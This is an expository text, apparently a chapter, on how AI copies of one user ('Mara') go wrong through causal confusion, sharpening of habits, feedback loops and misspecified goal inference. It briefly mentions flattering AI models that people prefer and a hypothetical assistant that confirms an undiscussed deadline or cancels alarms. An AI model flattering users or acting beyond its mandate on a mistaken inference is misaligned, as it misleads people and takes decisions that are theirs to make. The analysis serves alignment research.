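The same thing could happen on Mara's laptop. Suppose it switches to a focus mode and shows a moon in the corner of the screen whenever she opens her manuscript. The rule "write when the moon is showing" predicts every minute of her writing sessions except the first. An assistant that follows the rule will never start writing, because the moon appears only after someone has opened the manuscript.

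De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the model could see. In Atari games it appeared as a small number in the corner of the picture. Models with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong the model with the number predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately and still played worse. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which some models saw the car's recent path and others did not:

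| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who chose between these models by their accuracy on recordings would pick the one that drives worse. Testing a model of Mara on her past screen activity can mislead in the same way about how well it would act.

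To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any of its inputs switched off. They tried different combinations of inputs, either by running the network with each and recording the total score or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the combinations led to different actions. In two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to undo most of the damage. Asking the demonstrator also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games. If Mara's developers knew about the moon, they could hide it from the assistant. But a screen has thousands of details, and any of them could mislead the assistant in the same way.

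### Repeating the last action

People tend to keep doing what they are doing, so the previous action is often the best single predictor of the next. Suppose Mara switches between messages and writing eight times in her 480-minute day. A model that always predicts "the same as a minute ago" is right more than 98% of the time. But if that model ran her day, it would never switch tasks. It would spend the whole day on whichever task it started with, which would be messages on 60% of days and writing on the rest.

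*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. A related failure in driving is the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped for the next moment, so a copy that has its own speed as an input may stop at a light and never set off again.

LongNAP might have this fault too. Its test would not have revealed the fault, because the user had made every switch in the histories the model was given. If an agent such as SleepWalk carried out the predictions, the agent's actions would enter the history, and a model that relied on repetition could get stuck.

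The 2020 work reduced the problem in six simulated control tasks by training the model to discard information that revealed the previous action, but it helped little when the model worked from images. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the opposite fault in diffusion policies for robots, which relied too little on their past actions, and proposed training them to predict past actions as well as future ones. According to *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), this does not always help. Researchers disagree about whether these failures are causal confusion or ordinary distribution shift. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that, whatever the failures are called, each case has so far needed its own fix unless the developers asked the demonstrator for more labels.

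### What the system cannot see

A copy can also fail because it has too little information. Suppose Mara's editor phones on 60% of evenings, and Mara opens her messages first only on the mornings after those calls. Her laptop doesn't record the calls. A copy trained on the laptop's log scores best on its training objective by opening messages first with probability 0.6. Over a year, its total will closely match hers, but it will make the same choice as Mara on only 52% of mornings (0.6² + 0.4²). More mornings of data won't improve this, because the log doesn't show which evenings the editor called.

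Sometimes other observations make up for what is missing. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver reacts to car horns that the copy cannot hear. With front, rear and side views, the copy can still work out what the driver would do. Without the side view, every possible policy scores 0.5 on average, compared with the driver's 1. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a test that uses a diagram of what causes what to tell such cases apart. For Mara, a calendar entry that says "call with editor" might serve the same purpose as the side view, but a calendar seldom records a bad mood.

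The copy does even worse when the hidden circumstances change. If the editor goes on leave and the calls stop, Mara will start every morning with the book, but the copy will still open messages on 60% of mornings. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that recordings alone are not enough to identify the right policy if the right action depends on something hidden that becomes more or less common after the recording.

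Giving the assistant a longer history does not solve this. If Mara stays in her messages all morning after a call, her first few actions reveal whether there was one. But when the assistant is in control, the first few actions are its own. It opens messages more or less at random, finds in its history that "Mara" opened messages, and continues as if the editor had phoned. It might even confirm a new deadline that nobody has discussed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses this error as causal delusion and explains the brake light in the same way. A hazard made the driver brake, which turned on the light, but when the copy brakes, the light is no evidence of a hazard.

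History does help if the copy also learns from the consequences of its own actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner that can consult the demonstrator while it acts can come to match the demonstrator's average performance over time, if the hidden circumstances eventually become clear and early mistakes can be undone. Mara's assistant could safely search her inbox for a message that mentions last night's call. But if it confirmed the deadline first, it would learn about the call only after making a mistake it couldn't undo.

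## How can a copy strengthen the habits it learned?

A copy may do something Mara would never do in an unfamiliar situation, but in a familiar one it may do what she usually does even more often than she does. This can happen because the copy favours her most likely action, which is called sharpening, or because later versions learn from records of the copy's choices. Researchers have proved that both can happen and have measured them in working models. Using the copy can also strengthen a habit in Mara herself, because she has fewer chances to reconsider what it does for her and may come to act more like it. Experiments show people picking up a system's bias over a few hundred trials, but they did not follow one person and a copy of that person over months.

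### Picking the likeliest action

A policy gives each action a probability, but the system also needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a copy has learned that Mara opens messages first with probability 0.6. It can sample, which means choosing at random in the learned proportions, or it can always take the likeliest action. It can also do something in between, such as squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them so that they add up to 1:

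0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69.

| Rule | Messages first | Mornings on which the copy matches Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 60% | 52% |
| Square and rescale | 69% | 54% |
| Take the likeliest action | 100% | 60% |

The most accurate copy never starts with the book. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) describes the same problem for a film service. If a user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films and the system knows nothing else, always predicting romance is right 70% of the time, while predicting romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time. Knowing which films are popular doesn't necessarily help. In an example based on a public set of film ratings, the tenth most likely romance was still a slightly better guess than the most likely action film, so a list of the ten best guesses contained only romances.

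If a user makes a particular choice 60% of the time, a copy gets the highest accuracy by making that choice every time, which strengthens the habit. Training by log-likelihood does not cause this, because that score is highest when the copy gives the choice a probability of 60%. But developers often choose between finished models by accuracy. LongNAP's reward for close matches also favours a single best guess over a representative sample.

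Sharpening does the most damage when the system lacks the information that explains why the user's choices vary. For example, how Mara starts her day depends on whether the editor called the evening before. If the copy had a record of those calls, it would give starting with messages a probability of 1 after a call and 0 otherwise, and squaring would leave both numbers unchanged.

Training on people's ratings can make a model that started out sampling faithfully favour its most likely responses more strongly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this partly to raters' preference for familiar text. They found that in 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to call the more typical response more helpful. They measured typicality by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gave to the response.

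The usual training method maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y and r(y) is the reward. If a taste for the typical adds α log π₀(y) to the reward, the policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β),

where r_true is the reward for actual usefulness. For two equally useful responses, only the exponent on π₀ matters. When α equals β the exponent is 2, which turns 60% into 69%. When α is five times β the exponent is 6, and 60% becomes 92%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes what happens with no penalty at all: the best policy gives the highest-scoring response every time.

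Ratings can also strengthen a habit even when raters have no particular preference for typical responses. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), when there are two possible responses, training multiplies each one's starting probability by the probability that raters prefer it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose Mara opens messages 60% of the time, and the assistant has learned to suggest it equally often. If she also prefers that suggestion 60% of the time, training in effect counts her habit twice, and the result is again 69%.

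In practice the effect can be much stronger. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Developers can make a model's choices more even by raising a setting called temperature, but correcting some of the gaps that Jang and colleagues measured would require a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2.

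They also tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the requested distribution, its error rose from 0.24 before any instruction training to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 reproduced a 70/30 split almost exactly but did badly on the other four targets.

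An assistant built on such a model might open Mara's messages first every morning, even if the model correctly estimates that she does so on 60% of mornings. One way to avoid this is to have the model output the probabilities and let ordinary software make the random choice. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for writing. Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities made its poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

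Sharpening is not inevitable, however. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small language models on people's answers to three large surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. For Mara, the equivalent is the chance that two mornings begin the same way, which is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A copy that squares and rescales her probabilities scores 0.57, and one that always takes the most likely action scores 1.

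Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on the whole spread of answers that people gave. Before this training, the answers of three of the models typically coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and training reduced their variety. These results are compatible with those of Jang and colleagues, because instruction training mostly teaches a model to give one good answer instead of a range of answers.

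A single user may not supply enough data for this. With only 20 mornings, a copy's estimate of Mara's rate is correct on average, but errors in individual estimates still raise the average chance of two matching mornings from 0.52 to 0.544. With 100 mornings, the average is 0.525. Skobelev and colleagues give the general formula. It shows that this effect of small samples always pushes towards sharpening, although other errors can push the opposite way and outweigh it.

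Designers can also correct the system's output. Steck's method, called calibration, picks the list of films that maximises

(1 − λ) · (total predicted relevance) − λ · (mismatch with the user's history),

where the mismatch compares the shares of each genre in the list and in the history, and λ sets how much that matters. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers that shares its title with Steck's, note that calibration costs some accuracy and may preserve interests the user has lost. It also preserves habits the user regrets.

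### Learning from its own choices

More training on Mara's log brings a copy closer to the log, but that is a problem if the log includes what earlier copies did. Suppose the assistant starts half of Mara's mornings and she starts the other half, and the log doesn't show who did which. Each month the developer trains a new copy on the previous month's log, and every copy squares and rescales. If messages came first at rate p in one month's log, the rate in the next month's log is

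p′ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The first term comes from the mornings Mara starts and never changes. The second comes from the copy.

| Training log | Messages first in the log | Messages first in the new copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mara alone | 60% | 69% |
| After 1 month | 65% | 77% |
| After 2 months | 68% | 82% |
| After 3 months | 71% | 86% |
| After 5 months | 74% | 89% |
| In the long run | 75% | 90% |

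The drift stops at 75% because that is the average of Mara's 60% and the copy's 90%. If each month's records were added to the old ones instead of replacing them, the log would still move to 75%, but more slowly. A copy that sampled its actions would add mornings at 60%, so the log would change only by chance. A copy that always took the likeliest action would raise the log to 80% in the first month and keep it there. If Mara left every morning to the copy, the fourth squaring copy would open messages first on 99.8% of them.

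Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on this kind of drift. Suppose each new model differs from the rate in its training data by at most δ, and each round adds m records from people and k from the latest model. The model's rate can then never be further from the original human rate than

δ(m + k)/m.

Squaring and rescaling changes any rate by at most about 15 percentage points. In Mara's case m equals k, so the limit is about 30 points, and the copy's rise from 60% to 90% nearly reaches it.

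Their experiments produced both large and small drifts. In one, a model labelled the people in photographs and then learned from its own labels as well as human ones. For activities where 60% to 80% of the human labels were female (about 70% on average), the first model already chose female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 95% when the model had labelled half of the new pictures, and 97% when it had labelled four-fifths of them. For activities with mostly male labels, the model drifted towards male.

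In another experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the share the model labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. This model also picked the most likely label, but it fitted its training data so closely that its mistakes had roughly the same proportions as the data. Its overall accuracy improved as the dataset grew, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this small drift.

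The method of generating text also mattered. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early language model, on a mixture of human text and its own output. The average number of quotation marks in its text, a sign of repetition, grew from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the model searched for the most likely continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled.

Mara's developer could prevent the drift by recording which mornings the assistant started and leaving them out of the training data. This is harder when Mara and the assistant share a decision, such as when she accepts its suggestion.

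### Fewer second thoughts

Automation can strengthen a habit even without sharpening or retraining. Suppose Mara reaches for her messages on 80% of mornings, but a quarter of the time she changes her mind while the app loads, and opens the book instead. She therefore reads her messages on 60% of mornings. If the assistant has them ready the moment she reaches for them, she loses the pause in which she might change her mind, and the rate could rise to 80%.

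The closest evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then chose whether to change their answer. People working alone changed it 4.0% of the time. When an AI had just given the same answer, they changed it 0.3% of the time, and when the AI disagreed, 32.7%. A copy of Mara will usually agree with her, so it may make her less likely to change her mind.

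This evidence is suggestive at best, because a quick judgement about faces is not a habit. Agreement from another person also had almost the same effect as agreement from the AI. And automation can give Mara a chance to reconsider, because she has to decide whether to switch it on. She might make that decision more carefully than the ones she makes half asleep each morning.

### When people learn from the system

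Glickman and Sharot mainly asked whether a biased system makes people more biased. In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, with each group shown for half a second. Exactly half of the groups were more sad on average, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They largely corrected this bias as they went on.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers. When shown new groups of faces, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why, they trained it on other sets of answers, each with the same bias of three percentage points. The network's bias was also three points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Random answers gave it nothing else to learn, so it did best by always giving the most common answer, which is the sharpening that Steck described. The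 original answers were between these two cases, because people had been right only 63% of the time.

In the third stage, 50 new people first judged faces on their own and showed no overall bias. They then did 300 more trials, and in each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They had picked up the network's bias rather than simply copying its answer on each trial, because they gave these first answers before seeing the network's.

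Further groups of 50 helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. The table shows how often people answered "more sad" in the first and last blocks:

| Source of the answers | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 51% to 61% | 51% to 55% |
| Other people | 49% to 55% | No significant rise |

Both the stronger bias of the network's answers and the AI label contributed. The people whose answers appear in the bottom row had also seen first-stage judgements, but unlike the network, they did not exaggerate the bias.

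The effect also appeared in other tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside a program that overestimated by 25 points on average. Their estimates became about two points too high. In a follow-up with only the biased program, estimates became five points too high. A program that was always correct made people more accurate. People believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were about equally large.

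In another task, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. At first, they picked the white man 32% of the time. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and afterwards they picked the white man 38% of the time. The choices of a group who saw abstract patterns instead hardly changed.

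The study shows each half of a feedback loop separately, but not the full loop with one person. The people who picked up the network's bias were not those whose answers had trained it, and the network did not then learn from their answers. The researchers do not know how long the effect lasts. Mara might resist a copy that exaggerates her own habit because she recognises it, or she might accept it more easily because it feels normal.

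Other experiments suggest that people can adapt in ways they would approve of. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People who believed they were training an AI were more willing to reject unfair splits, even though this lost them money. WashU, the researchers' university, reports that they kept doing this after learning that their decisions were no longer training anything. If Mara knows that her assistant is learning from her, she might start writing earlier to set it a good example. The recording would then overstate how often she writes first, but she might also end up with a better habit.

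*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering responses from AI models made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. People also trusted and preferred the flattering models, so training models on people's approval could reinforce the flattery.

### Recommender feedback loops

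Recommender systems provide the longest record of people using software that learns from them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item, μ, changes whenever the system shows it. In the simulation, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For an item that reinforces itself, a click raises μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers μ by δ.

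When μ is 0, the user clicks half the time and the expected change in μ is zero. When μ is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises μ by 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ on average. The user then clicks more often, which raises μ further. When μ is below 0, the user clicks less than half the time, so μ tends to fall further.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a user's interest in an item grows or falls without limit, with probability 1, if the system keeps showing it. The main condition is that strong interest tends to grow by at least some fixed amount with each showing, and strong dislike tends to deepen in the same way. In their simulations, each of four recommenders that chose items strategically soon settled on the five most self-reinforcing ones. This happened faster when the recommender was given the user's exact interests than when it had to learn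 them from clicks, so a more accurate model of Mara might be worse for her. Recommending at random slowed the process but did not stop it.

The proposed remedy is to keep adding new items, so the system doesn't have to show any one item indefinitely. This might help a film service, but Mara faces the same choice between messages and the book every morning.

The theorem assumes that interest in an item keeps reinforcing itself, but people often get bored. If enough repetition makes an item less appealing, the theorem no longer applies. The model therefore shows that runaway habits are possible, but not how common they are.

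Evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. They also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against such narrowing. On Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that people's own choices limited the political views they encountered more than the algorithm did.

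In a later experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual personalised one for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or other key attitudes.

This counts against the idea that personalised feeds quickly push people's opinions to extremes, although three months may be too short for a slow effect to appear. It is weaker evidence about habits like Mara's. People's political opinions have many sources besides a feed, whereas her assistant would be involved every time she sat down to work. The clearest change in the experiment was also in how much time people spent on the platforms, which is a behaviour rather than an opinion.

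## Can a person's goals be worked out from their behaviour?

A model that imitates Mara repeats or strengthens her habits because it has no information about which ones she wants to keep. A system that infers her goals could in principle do better, but very different goals can produce the same behaviour.

Mara snoozes her alarm on 80% of mornings. Perhaps she values the extra sleep more than an early start, in which case she is choosing well and a helpful assistant would let her sleep. Or perhaps she values early mornings but gives too much weight to whatever is immediate, in which case a helpful assistant would get her out of bed. Suppose getting up brings 6 points of discomfort now and 10 points of benefit later in the day, and she counts anything later at half its value. When the alarm rings, she compares 6 points of discomfort with 5 of benefit, and snoozes. The evening before, both are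 in the future, so she halves both, compares 3 with 5, and sets the alarm.

A third possibility is that she reliably acts against her own aims, picking whichever option she thinks is worse. That would be odd, but the record of her snoozing doesn't rule it out.

### What the snooze rate reveals

Most methods of goal inference assume that people choose noisily, taking better options more often but not always. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, give the standard formula:

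P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/σ).

Q(a) is the value to the person of option a, including whatever she expects to follow from it, and σ is the amount of noise. It is convenient to write β for 1/σ and call it her consistency. When there are two options, only the difference in their values matters. If d is the value of snoozing minus the value of getting up, then

P(snooze) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

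Setting this to 0.8 gives e^(βd) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so βd = ln 4, or about 1.39. The snooze rate fixes this product, but neither of its factors:

| Strength of preference for snoozing (d) | Consistency (β) | Snooze rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 1.39 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.139 | 10 | 80% |
| −1.39 | −1 | 80% |

In the last row, Mara acts against her aims. Researchers normally exclude this case by assuming that β is positive. But with a positive β, the formula always treats what a person does most often in a situation as what she prefers there, so it can never classify a frequent habit as a mistake.

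The formula doesn't show whether Mara makes mistakes. Economists usually assume that a person always picks her best option, and that her choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects them, such as a bad night's sleep. On that reading, Mara was right both to snooze on 80% of mornings and to get up on the others. Some machine learning researchers instead treat the randomness as error.

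Goals are harder to infer when actions have later consequences, because a system then has to separate what Mara enjoys from what she does for the sake of something else. A reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of its probability always fits the behaviour perfectly. Snoozing then scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 and getting up scores ln 0.2 = −1.61. The difference is 1.39, so with β = 1 the formula returns the original 80%. Under this reward, every situation has the same value (zero), so planning ahead has no benefit. Suppose Mara walks to the kitchen every morning because the coffee machine is there, and someone moves the machine to her study. A reward for coffee predicts that she will go to the study, while the logarithmic reward predicts that she will keep walking to the kitchen.

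Researchers can narrow the possibilities with more information. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments that work differently enough. Watching Mara before and after the coffee machine moved would be a small example. Researchers can also fix the value of one option in advance. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that abandoning a story was worth exactly zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. Both approaches also assume the noisy-choice formula. Without that assumption, Mara's trips to the study wouldn't show that she wants coffee, because she would also go there if she wanted the opposite and always acted against her aims.

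### The easy goal inference problem

An assistant sees only some of what Mara does, but even complete data might not be enough to work out her goals. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem because it leaves out the practical obstacles, and he considers it wide open.

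If someone asked Mara whether she wanted to get up, the table would include her answer, but that answer is also behaviour. It helps show what she wants only if the system assumes that what she says is a better guide than what she does at seven in the morning, and the table doesn't contain that assumption.

Predicting Mara more accurately does not solve the problem either, because a perfect model of her would snooze on 80% of mornings, just as she does. To do better than Mara, a system has to discard some of what she does, and the error model determines which parts. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

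Developers usually improve a model by checking its predictions against data, but they can't check a model of people's mistakes this way because no entry in the table is marked as a mistake. Christiano doubts that describing people's mistakes is any easier than describing their behaviour as a whole. If we asked instead what the human brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. He also accepts that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was badly defined.

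### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why that rule fails here. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains Mara's policy π if p(R) = π. Their starting point is a short theorem:

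For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. Because this planner produces π whatever the reward function is, Mara's behaviour is compatible with wanting to finish the book, wanting never to finish it, or wanting only something unrelated, such as stamps.

A planner that ignores what the person wants is a poor explanation, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, three of the worst explanations are among the simplest:

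- Mara wants nothing, and π is just what she does.
- Mara wants to do exactly what she does. Each action in π earns 1 point, every other action earns 0, and she takes the action with the most points.
- Mara hates everything she does. Each action in π costs her 1 point, every other action costs nothing, and she always takes the worst one available.

Each of these needs a program for π and a few extra lines. Running the planner of any correct explanation on its reward function produces π, so the explanation is already nearly a program for π. No correct explanation can therefore be much shorter than these.

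Simplicity also isn't enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. We can take any sensible account of Mara, in which she wants R and plans with p, reverse the sign of every reward, and add a step to the planner that reverses the signs back before planning. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, but in it she wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

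Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the three bad ones. The reasonable account would have to state the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include that difference. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The reasonable account would therefore need information about whoever was judging Mara, which is not in her behaviour.

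The result also depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right account of Mara was a single character, but they would need to know the right account first. The argument holds for ordinary languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the account in which Mara wants nothing runs about as fast as π.

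The theorem concerns only behaviour, so looking inside a person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If she were a computer program, a reader could tell which from her code, but only by knowing what its variables stood for. A brain scan would be even harder to interpret for the same reason.

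It may still be possible to know what Mara wants, but anyone who infers it from her behaviour has added an assumption about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare their result with David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be the case.

### What happens when the error model is wrong

Any working system has to choose an error model, and the choice can reverse its conclusions. An essay on inverse reinforcement learning by Steinhardt and Evans simulates a case similar to Mara's book. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work and gets a reward for finishing, which shrinks slightly with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day. A program estimates how much she values finishing from whether she works or waits.

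Someone who planned perfectly would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a program that assumes perfect planning plus random noise therefore assigns a probability close to 1 that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she does it on the ninth day, the program's estimate of what she wants returns to roughly where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second program, which also allows for Alice overweighting the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. If Mara goes three months without writing, the first program would infer that she doesn't want to write a book.

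Other mistaken assumptions lead to similar errors. If a system is built on the assumption that people know everything relevant, it may infer that someone who walks to a café that has closed wanted a walk, or that someone who keeps forgetting her password enjoys resetting it. Steinhardt and Evans also ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has revealed anything about his values. The same doubt applies to Mara when she presses the snooze button half asleep.

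Testing a system's predictions may not reveal that it has inferred the wrong goal. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys the work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model with the correct goal but a slightly wrong idea of her plan could easily score lower, and a developer who picked the more accurate model would then pick the one with the wrong goal.

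*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of error damaged inference far more than the errors themselves did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because a distant one was out of sight. A program using the noisy-choice model inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. When the program modelled the errors correctly, they sometimes improved inference. The noisy-choice formula suggests why. If Mara's consistency is known, how often she slips shows how strongly she prefers an option, whereas choices without any slips would show only which option she prefers.

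### How accurate the error model has to be

No model of a person's errors will ever be exactly right, and in the worst case a nearly correct one gives badly wrong goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They showed that, for tasks with continuous actions, the model can be arbitrarily close to the person's behaviour in every situation while the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. Their proof makes the person differ from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. In an example with a single recorded action, people with one rare goal are a billion times as likely as the model assumes to choose an action in a tiny range around the recorded one.

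Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in exactly the places where someone happened to record them. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions under which small errors stay small. If θ stands for the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ for the inferred ones, they proved that on average

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures how sharply each action points to one best-fitting reward. Halving D halves the bound, so better error models are worth working on. The main condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. This condition fails in at least one simple navigation task.

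The researchers also tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played, and many crashed too early because they misjudged gravity. A program tried to infer the pad's position from a copy of the players' pooled behaviour. Its estimate became more accurate as the assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards how people really played. This is encouraging, but the task had only one unknown number, and the researchers knew the right answer. Their theory also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

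Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that even very mild errors in the model of a person can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward numbers. Multiplying all of Mara's points by a thousand makes that distance large without changing any decision. The distance between a tiny reward and its negative is small, even though they lead to opposite decisions. Their measure is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order.

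Mara's alarm shows how both results can hold. Suppose the system knows that getting up costs her 6 points and that her consistency is 1.39. An 80% snooze rate then means that, when the alarm rings, getting up seems worse than snoozing by exactly 1 point. The later benefit, multiplied by the weight she gives to the future, must therefore equal 5. The system infers the benefit by dividing 5 by whatever weight it assumes:

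| Assumed weight on later benefits | Inferred benefit of getting up | Worth the cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | No |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | No |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 10 | Yes |

This example fits both the reassuring result and the gloomy one. Changing the weight from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the inferred benefit by only 0.7 points, but that is enough to reverse whether Mara appears better off getting up. The reversal matters little on any single morning, because the two options are nearly equal. It would matter more if an assistant acted on it every day, for example by cancelling her alarms.

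### Testing the person instead of watching

More observation will not necessarily reveal the right error model. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who choose repeatedly between options that succeed or fail, and learn from the results. They proved that a user who misperceives results at a fixed rate makes choices with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased user facing different success rates. Suppose 60% of Mara's writing sessions go well, but she notices only two-thirds of the good ones. She will choose between writing and messages exactly as she would if she saw her sessions accurately but only 40% went well. In the first case she needs encouragement, while in the second she may need a different project. In simulations, programs that saw up to 800 choices did no better than chance at telling such users apart.

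An observer who also saw the true results could tell them apart. Those results are easy to observe for some tasks, but a laptop can't log whether a writing session went well. The user is best placed to judge that, but their judgement is in doubt.

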